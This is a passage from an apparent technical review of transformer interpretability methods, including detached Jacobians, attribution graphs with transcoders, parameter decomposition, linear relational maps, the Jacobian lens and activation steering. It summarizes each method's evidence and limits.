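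Ordinary Jacobians give some independent support. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated each layer's Jacobian on 1,000 text samples and multiplied the Jacobians together. They then measured the effective rank, a count of directions weighted by how strongly each one passes through the model. It was about 7 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so the model learned most of this narrowing.

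Fernando and Guitchounts computed their Jacobians, which they call exact, by passing each token's vector through each layer by itself. A lone token always gives itself an attention weight of 1, so the calculation leaves out both the other tokens and any change in the attention pattern. The result therefore mainly concerns the MLPs, the normalization and the path through the attention values. A low rank in these Jacobians means that small changes to a vector affect the final state along only a few directions. Golden's detached Jacobian does not describe the effect of small changes, so its rank has a different meaning.

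Golden also used the matrices to steer models. He calculated the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and mixed the result into that layer:

(new activation) = λ f(x_new) + (1 − λ) J⁺(x_steer) x_new.

Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge, in sentences about Arizona and New York. Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture "actual semantic representations". But the matrix f(x_steer)x_steerᵀ/‖x_steer‖² could have a similar effect, because it returns a multiple of the activation for "The Golden Gate" for any new input. The three examples show that the output of Golden's matrices contains information about the bridge, but not that the matrices describe how the models computed it.

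### What freezing predicts

A stronger test compares a frozen model's attributions with the effects of real interventions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this in *RelP* with 100 pairs of prompts in which a model must identify who receives an object. They measured the real effects by activation patching and estimated them from gradients, as in attribution patching, both with and without freezing.

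For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for the frozen version. Freezing improved the estimates across eight models from four families, most of all for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a separate test on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the frozen version found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, a slower method that averages gradients over many steps. A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the real effects, but they can still be too large or too small.

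The Swish example suggests why an inaccurate slope can give better estimates. Replacing an activation is usually a large change, and the frozen slope is exact for one large change, removing the whole input, while the ordinary derivative is exact only in the limit of tiny changes. Freezing doesn't always have this advantage. With a frozen normalization scale, the estimates miss any effect a component has through the vector's length, as with confidence neurons.

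Freezing also lets researchers follow contributions through a whole model one layer at a time, which is not possible with the formula f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖². Golden calculated the full matrices for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B in about 10 seconds, without any training. Longer texts require approximations. For a text of just over 400 tokens, he could calculate only the leading direction for each token on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Attribution graphs, which trace a model's output back through features, also rely on frozen attention weights and normalization scales.

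## Attribution graphs and what they leave unexplained

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model turned one prompt into one output. To build it, researchers freeze the attention weights and normalization scales, as they do for the detached Jacobian, but they replace the MLP blocks with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret. The units that are active on the prompt become nodes in the graph.

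### Replacing the MLP blocks

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce an activation through a wide layer in which few units are active at a time. An encoder matrix turns the activation into a list of feature strengths, a nonlinear function sets most of them to zero, and a decoder matrix adds up the directions of the remaining features. These features describe the activation, but they are hard to trace through an MLP block because each is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

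Their solution was the transcoder. It has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Its features at layer ℓ read the residual stream x_ℓ through an encoder matrix E_ℓ:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ).

They then write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer, so the substitute for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

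ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k,

where D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder matrix from layer k to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs 0. It lacks even the positive homogeneity of ReLU. With a threshold of 1, an input of 1.5 gives 1.5, but half that input gives 0.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

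### Where the graph is linear

For each prompt, the researchers record the original model's attention patterns and normalization scales, and the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction. They then build a local replacement model that reuses the recorded patterns and scales and adds the differences back as constants. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but only because it is built to do so, as with the detached Jacobian.

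In this model, the residual stream that a feature t reads is a sum of token embeddings, error vectors and the vectors that earlier features wrote. Frozen attention heads carry these terms between tokens through fixed matrices, and t takes the inner product of the total with its encoder vector e_t. Every step is linear, so an earlier feature s with activation a_s contributes

A_{s→t} = a_s Σ_ℓ e_tᵀ J_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}.

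Here d_{s,ℓ} is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ per unit of its activation, and the sum covers the layers from s up to t. J_ℓ is the Jacobian of the frozen model from layer ℓ to t's layer. It leaves out paths through other features, which have their own edges. The edges into t, including those from embeddings and error vectors, add up to t's input before JumpReLU.

The remaining nonlinearity is JumpReLU. Suppose feature t has a threshold of 1 and two earlier features contribute 0.7 and 0.6. The input is 1.3, so t is active at 1.3, and the two edges account for this exactly. But neither contribution reaches the threshold alone, so removing the smaller one lowers t by 1.3 instead of 0.6. The interaction term, starting with both off, is 1.3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.3. An edge therefore measures a contribution to a feature's input, which can differ greatly from the effect on its output.

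### Adding 36 and 59

The same structure limits what a single feature can compute. If a feature's input f adds separate contributions from two numbers, then f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4). A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, for the same reason that no threshold on an affine map computes XOR. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and it implies that intermediate features must exist.

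Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. On one path in the attribution graph for this prompt, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits. This feature then activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, with features for values near 92. The paths then combine to activate features for sums ending in 95.

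To check the graph, the researchers set groups of features to the negative of their original activations:

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| Numbers ending in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the size estimate mostly survives, and the answer becomes 98 |
| Numbers ending in 9 | The answer becomes 91 |
| The lookup feature for 6 and 9 | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sums ending in 95 | The answers spread over a wider range |

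The answer 98 keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested an attribution graph for factual recall, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as the graph predicted.

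These graphs describe single prompts, and *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, 2025) calls them "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The paper also reports that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, such as the spirals on which models place numbers, because training rewards preserving information but not its geometry. The addition graph contains lookup features instead of a spiral. Ameisen and colleagues regard the lookup and circular accounts as complementary. They think the features show high- and low-precision versions of the circular method, but that some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, have no simple description in terms of circles.

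If feature s affects feature t without passing through attention, the edge between them includes a weight that is the same for every prompt, an inner product of decoder and encoder vectors. But with millions of features, many of these weights reflect interference. Among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Restricting the analysis to features that were active on addition prompts made most connections understandable. Weighting connections by how often features occur together also helped, but this works poorly for inhibition, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active alongside it.

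### How closely the graphs match the model

Without the recorded corrections, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar gap in image models. Performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, but was worse when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

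In an attribution graph, the corrections appear as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation cannot be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt. For one example prompt, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

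The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at each of two steps, only 64% of the influence traces back to the prompt. The separate transcoders also produce longer paths. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

Such averages don't show the cases where the method fails completely. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why Claude refused. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

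Interventions agree with the graphs reasonably well, though not in detail. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the changes in later features with the influence calculated from the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers, and the sizes of the changes could diverge drastically. They suspect that the frozen normalization scales are responsible, because these do not adjust when a disturbance lengthens the residual stream vector.

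Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is also automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed linear calculation that an intervention almost has to confirm. Only indirect effects, which pass through other features, and changes in the model's output really test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the output, so the output "Sacramento" is better evidence than a drop in the features next to "Texas". But disturbing an arbitrary set of features might also change the output, so *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares labelled groups of features with random groups of the same size from the same layers.

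The labels need a similar control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as high on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. However, the random models' features mostly responded to single tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model learned to compute.

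### Error that a linear map can predict

Larger dictionaries of features might remove the unexplained error, depending on what it consists of. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the error x − SAE(x) that sparse autoencoders leave when reconstructing an activation x from Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B, plus a constant, to predict this error from x.

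If an autoencoder has failed to learn one of several orthogonal features, its error is that feature's part of the activation, which a projection matrix can predict perfectly. If the autoencoder has learned the feature but applies a threshold of 0.5, a feature strength of 0.4 leaves an error of 0.4, while a strength of 0.8 leaves none. No linear map can reproduce this error, because doubling the activation would double the map's output instead of reducing it to zero.

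The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder, and about half in typical cases. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance when the number of active features per token was fixed. Allowing more active features reduced it, consistent with the threshold example. Choosing the same number of active features by a better method reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part.

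Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear part probably does not consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn. Their evidence for this is modest. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. These autoencoders reconstructed the residual stream, so the percentages don't apply directly to error nodes, which come from transcoders.

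### Why attention goes where it does

The original attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they also leave out how the model computes those patterns. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to this prediction but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Elhage and colleagues had already used induction heads to explain such copying in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is in this respect "a kind of regression". *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the same criticism of several methods that trace features.

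Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap with the bilinear form of the attention score. If the attending token's vector is Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ and the other token's is Σⱼ bⱼuⱼ, with features vᵢ and uⱼ of strengths aᵢ and bⱼ, the score is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ vᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K uⱼ,

plus terms for biases and errors. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so 100 active features on each side give 10,000 terms. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features for names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token attracted attention. When the researchers suppressed these features in the attention scores of the relevant heads, the model predicted typical names for aunts instead.

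The method also found a mechanism the researchers had not expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour matched, and others if it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads' scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the question.

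The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so to explain attention this way, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, edges through the MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the given prompt. A token's attention score also doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because softmax makes the weight depend on the other tokens' scores too.

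Other researchers simplify attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses further training to make attention sparse. After this training, five attention components working in parallel between the same two tokens carried 80% of the attribution from "large" features to the answer "small" in a prompt about opposites. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which heads compare tokens into a few interpretable low-rank parts.

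A team at Fudan University replaces both the attention layers and the MLP blocks with sparse units. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The attention units still leave some error unexplained, and *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which describes the units, covers this "dark matter" in an appendix.

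### Splitting the weights

A transcoder can miss part of a computation because it only imitates the model. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the model's own weights into components that add up to the original. Training looks for components such that any one input needs only a few of them. The first method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), made each component as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) criticizes its memory cost and its sensitivity to training settings, and instead splits each weight matrix into matrices of rank one:

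W = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢᵀ, so Wx = Σᵢ pᵢ(qᵢ·x).

This holds exactly for every input. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) is the sum of one matrix that contains only its first column and another that contains only its second. On the input (1, 0), the second matrix contributes nothing. Splitting the same matrix by rows would be equally exact, but both parts would be needed more often, so a preference for few components per input favours the column split.

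Although the components add up to the weights, their effects on the output need not add up, because a network is not linear in its weights. If w₁ = a + b and w₂ = c + d, the two-layer network w₂w₁x contains four products, such as cax and dbx, each combining one component from each layer. Researchers therefore have to remove components and check whether the remaining ones still produce the output.

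In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied a newer version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed the attention layers too, and built attribution graphs with weight components as nodes. In their summary, they call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the model is about half the size of GPT-2 Small. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, trained only selected components of the same model. Results improved when its author switched to the single component whose label mentioned only German. The author presents this as an exploratory check that the components capture real structure.

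## One affine map for many inputs

The matrices that Golden calculated reproduce a model's output for one input, and each new input needs new matrices. The claim that a single affine map works for many inputs is much stronger, because the map stays fixed while the inputs change and so can turn out to be wrong. Its success on inputs not used to construct it is evidence about the network.

### From one layer to the next

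Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well one map could turn a language model's activations at one layer into those at the next. They put the activations for many tokens into the rows of two matrices, X for the first layer and Y for the second. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, they divided each matrix by the square root of its sum of squared entries. The linearity score is then

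1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and A can be any matrix. Since ‖Y‖² is now 1, the score is the share of the variance in Y that the best map explains. Subtracting the averages gives the map a free constant, so it is affine.

In models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, the scores were typically about 0.99. They fell markedly when the researchers subtracted each layer's input from its output. A transformer layer produces y = x + g(x), where x is the copy that the residual stream carries forward and g(x) is what the layer adds. If g(x) is much shorter than x, a map that returns x predicts y well. For example, if g(x) is a tenth as long as x and uncorrelated with it, x accounts for 1/1.01 of the variance of y. The layer then scores 0.99 even if no affine map can predict any of g(x), though it would score 0 without the copy. Razzhigaev and colleagues found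 that the layers' contributions were small compared with the stream.

The score is also an average over tokens. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, the errors were much larger for a few tokens than for the rest. The researchers suspect that rare, strongly nonlinear features on such tokens greatly influence what the model does.

With the copy included, the linearity scores fell gradually during pretraining in every model examined. Without the copy, they rose during fine-tuning for all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, by between 0.004 and 0.382. In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the layers less linear by pretraining small models with a penalty that pushed successive layers' activations towards the same direction. Linearity fell, and a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. The drop in linearity is puzzling because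 the penalty makes successive layers more alike. One possible reason is that the model compensated with more nonlinear processing in what each layer added.

Razzhigaev and colleagues removed a few of the most linear layers with little harm, and replacing them with trained linear maps did less damage than removing them. But small errors add up over many layers. When Balogh replaced half of GPT-2 Medium's MLP blocks with affine maps, perplexity more than tripled, although replacing any one block in GPT-2 Large had little effect.

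### From a subject to a fact

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues tried to replace many layers at once, but only for one kind of task, decoding relations. A relation such as "plays the instrument" links a subject, Miles Davis, to an object, the trumpet. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts the next token. For a fixed prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", the remaining layers compute o = F(s).

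If F were affine, its Jacobian would be the same for every musician. The researchers calculated the Jacobian Jᵢ for eight example subjects sᵢ and averaged the results:

W = mean of Jᵢ, b = mean of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

Their approximation is

o ≈ βWs + b,

where β is a number that makes the map steeper. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's own. They call this rate faithfulness.

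The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, from capital cities to the past tenses of verbs. Most results are for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and cover only facts it got right. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on more than half of the subjects. Adding a fixed vector to s and ordinary linear regression on eight examples both did worse. The regression uses only eight pairs of activations, whereas each Jacobian also describes how the output responds to a small change in any direction.

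For the editing test, the researchers ran the map backwards. To make GPT-J change Miles Davis's instrument to Cat Stevens's, they took the final activations o for Davis and o′ for Stevens and added

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

to Davis's activation s. W† is an approximate inverse of W that ignores the directions W almost erases, because a full inverse would amplify noise along them. GPT-J then wrote that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Such edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, while average faithfulness was 59%. The comparison favours editing, because the researchers had chosen the layer and the rank of W† for each relation to make the edits work. An edit also needs only to push s in a useful direction, since the model's own later layers still compute the answer.

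The method failed on some relations that the model knew well. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no affine map matched it on more than 6% of them. The worst results were mostly for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

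Where a map works, it can reveal information that the model doesn't output. In one test, each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top prediction was correct for 2% of these prompts. The relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the correct answer first for 54%.

### Why the slope had to be increased

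If F were affine, the right value of β would be 1. On GPT-J, average faithfulness was 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25. It was still 17% at β = 0, where only the constant b remains and every subject gets the same answer.

W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. For the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues report, the true change was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted, though W predicted the direction of the change better than its size. In an affine map, the change in output is homogeneous of degree 1 in the change in input, so a step a thousand times as long has a thousand times the effect. A Jacobian gives the effect of tiny steps, and the step from one musician to another changed the output by more than scaling up that effect would predict.

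Hernandez and colleagues point to layer normalization, which discards the scale of its input. A small example shows how this can make the averaged Jacobian too small. Suppose F divides a vector by its length, and the two example subjects are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from the first to the second changes the output by (−1, 1). The Jacobian at (1, 0) maps changes along (1, 0) to zero, so it predicts a change of (0, 1). Likewise, the Jacobian at (0, 1) predicts (−1, 0). Their average, (−½, ½), has the right direction but half the right size, so β = 2 corrects it. The measured ratios are larger than 2, so other nonlinear steps probably contribute too.

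The constant b also reflects a failure of scaling. If F were homogeneous of degree 1, Euler's theorem would make Jᵢsᵢ equal to F(sᵢ), and b would be zero. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested what happens without it:

| Relations | Model | Faithfulness with the constant | Without it (Ws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 relations between forms of a word | GPT-J | 95% | 90% |
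| Other relations | GPT-J | 61% | 40% |
| Plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | Llama-7B | 68% | 56% |
| Colours of things, in several languages | Llama-7B | 70% | 19% |

They suggest that the model may encode relations between word forms as "truly linear". The test is too weak to establish this. Faithfulness depends only on the top token, and the final normalization removes the vector's length, so Ws passes if it points in roughly the right direction. If a function is homogeneous of degree 2, its Jacobian times the input is twice its output. That product has the same direction as the output, so it would also pass, even though the function isn't linear.

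In the original study, Hernandez and colleagues fixed β once per model and fitted only the layer and the rank of W† to each relation. For GPT-J they used a β of 2.25, the value at which faithfulness and editing success agreed best across relations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes this correctly but fits a separate β for each relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) also fits one per relation, and wrongly says the original study did the same. Xia and Kalita used 7 for their whole dataset. Faithfulness scores from these papers are not directly comparable, because a separate β gives every relation one more adjustable number. Rohweder and colleagues also chose β and the layer on the same subjects that they scored, which can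 inflate the result.

Their paper offers another way to see why β helps. It rewrites the map (with a constant that also depends on β) as

mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)].

The first term is the average output for the example subjects, so it doesn't depend on the new subject. When β is small, this term dominates, and the map gives nearly the same output for every subject.

### Why some relations work and others fail

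Merullo and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject and its object appeared together in the OLMo models' training text. The average count correlated more strongly with editing success (0.82) than the count of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Editing success was consistently above 90% once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held both early in training and at the end.

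The link was strong enough that a regression could estimate how often an object had appeared in the training data from the quality of the relation's map and the model's confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual count.

Models also recall frequent facts best, so a correlation can't show whether frequency makes a relation linear or simply makes the model good at it. The relation between stars and their constellations partly separates the two. Its subjects and objects appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still answered 84% of the questions correctly, but edits worked only 44% of the time.

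Rohweder and colleagues proposed that linearity depends more on the subject than on the relation. On OLMo-3-7B, the affine map for capital cities matched the model on 87.5% of countries, and the map for people's fathers matched it on 7.5% of people. Over all 28 relations tested, the rates ran from 5% for chief executives to 100% for countries' languages. To predict these rates, the researchers built an entity lens. For a country with activation s, it uses eight other countries with activations sᵢ and calculates

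mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where each Jacobian comes from a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", with the country's name in place of the brackets. The result gives every token a score for how strongly the model associates it with this country compared with the others.

The researchers then looked up in this list the rank of the model's own answer to a relation, such as the name of a country's capital. Relations whose answers typically ranked higher tended to have more faithful affine maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74, even though the lens used no information about the relation.

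An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues supports this picture. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model named both cities correctly. They combined the constant for "capital city" with the linear part for "largest city". This mixture named 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original map, and the constant alone named none. The constant therefore seems to specify the kind of answer, while the linear part supplies what goes with the subject. A sum of the two can be enough, without any interaction between subject and relation. For example, if a word gets one point for going with France and one for being a capital, Paris gets two points, while "euro" and "Tokyo" get one each. In the opposite swap, however, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8, so the linear parts are not fully interchangeable.

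The entity lens has clear limits as an explanation:

- Its correlation with faithfulness was lower in six other models, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B it was only 0.34 until the researchers added a line break before the prompt, which raised it to 0.66. A simpler method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to s reached 0.79 there.
- The number of possible answers matters as well. An affine map can guess the gender of a name by choosing between two words, even if the name is not "known for" its gender. Parents and chief executives are nearly unique to each subject, and their maps failed more often than the lens predicted.
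- Some scores are misleading because they count only the first token. Asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people.
- Within a single relation, the lens was a poor guide to which individual facts the map would get right. The median correlation was 0.24.

Co-occurrence in the training data correlated with faithfulness at only 0.46 in this study. That doesn't contradict the earlier 0.82, which was for editing success in different models, but it leaves much of the variation in faithfulness unexplained.

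Low faithfulness may also be a fault of the method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained an affine classifier on thousands of sentences instead of averaging a few Jacobians. The classifier used the activation for a sentence alone to predict the probabilities the model would give each possible answer when asked, for example, which tense the sentence was in. For tense and truthfulness, its predictions agreed with both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.9 or more. The Jacobian method came close only for truthfulness, and its results depended heavily on β.

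The comparison is uneven because the two methods used different prompts and the classifier had far more data. The classifier also chose among at most 20 answers, so an affine map might be unable to pick out a chief executive from hundreds of names. But the classifier's success shows that a Jacobian map's failure doesn't prove that the storage is nonlinear. Results also varied by model. The classifier scored 0.98 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma at identifying a sentence's language. Changing the answer words from "True" and "False" to "Valid" and "Invalid" made little difference for Llama but a substantial one for Gemma, especially in early layers.

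### The Jacobian lens

A relation's map serves many subjects but only one kind of question. The Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer for every text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic, and it is the tool behind the readings through an averaged Jacobian in earlier sections. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

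J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding. The output is a ranking of the words that h would, on average over many contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

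Entity lenses and relation maps average over a handful of similar prompts. Gurnee and colleagues average over unrelated texts to separate the outputs an activation generally makes more likely from how the model uses that activation in the current prompt. They also leave out the constant term, so multiplying J_ℓ by any positive number leaves the ranking unchanged and the lens needs no β.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token midway through the sentence, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the copied sentence. To check that the model uses such directions, the researchers asked it to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of its activations with the "Rugby" one, it answered "Rugby".

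Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with two older ones on six sets of prompts, each of which required an intermediate idea that was neither in the prompt nor the next word:

| Lens | Map before the unembedding | Predicting the next token | Finding the intermediate idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Second | Second |
| Tuned lens | Affine, trained to match the model's final prediction | Best | Worst |
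| Jacobian lens | Average Jacobian | Worst in most layers | Best |

The tuned lens tended to give the model's final answer rather than its intermediate predictions. In early layers, its matrix was nearly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens came only from its constant, which is the same for every input. The relation map with β = 0 also used only its constant, and it was right 17% of the time. An affine map can thus predict a model's output fairly well without using the activation it is supposed to explain.

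The Jacobian lens poorly approximates the computation on any particular text, as its next-token predictions show. Its success is evidence only that many directions have a similar effect in very different contexts. In roughly the first third of the layers, even this doesn't hold, and the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could put into words, or whether they hold such content in a form that an average Jacobian doesn't capture.

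### The claim that networks are almost linear

Some researchers argue from results like these that networks are almost linear inside. They mean that a network first converts its input into features that combine by addition and scaling, and later converts those features into an output, though the whole map from input to output is nonlinear. They cite the success of linear probes and of simple edits to activations as evidence. They also note that functions such as ReLU are nearly linear, and that linear representations may be easier to learn and generalize better. If they are right, people could understand and control networks with fairly simple tools.

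The usual reply is that researchers search mostly with linear tools, which can find only linear structure. Linear algebra is also the mathematics they know best, so the number of linear features in the literature partly reflects where they have looked. Such a search can miss features like the token positions that the recurrent networks stored as the magnitude of a vector.

This reply is strongest against the Jacobian lens. The lens returns a list of words for any activation, and a meaningless list could mean either that the content is missing or that it is represented nonlinearly. The reply is weaker against the relation maps, which have to match answers that the model computes nonlinearly. The maps can therefore fail, and about half of them did. These failures are evidence against a general claim of near-linearity, though Valer and colleagues' results suggest that better-fitted maps would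 succeed in some of these cases.

Whether a layer is "almost" linear depends on the measure. A layer with a score of 0.99 looks linear by share of variance, but the remaining 1% may contain everything the layer added. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mismatch between variance and influence when they split the model's vectors for various concepts into a part made of a few Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%, even though the researchers scaled both changes to the same size. The more influential part was linear here, but a small nonlinear part could be just as important.

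The relation maps also don't test additivity directly, because each test changes only one subject in a fixed prompt.

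## Adding vectors to a model's activations

Each test of a relation map changed one subject in a fixed prompt, so it could not show whether the effects of separate changes add up. Steering can show this. A researcher adds a vector v to an activation h at one layer,

h → h + αv,

and the model's own later layers compute the rest. The steering vector v is usually the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones. The number α sets its strength.

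If the later layers formed an affine map F with matrix W, the change in their output would be

F(h + αv) − F(h) = αWv.

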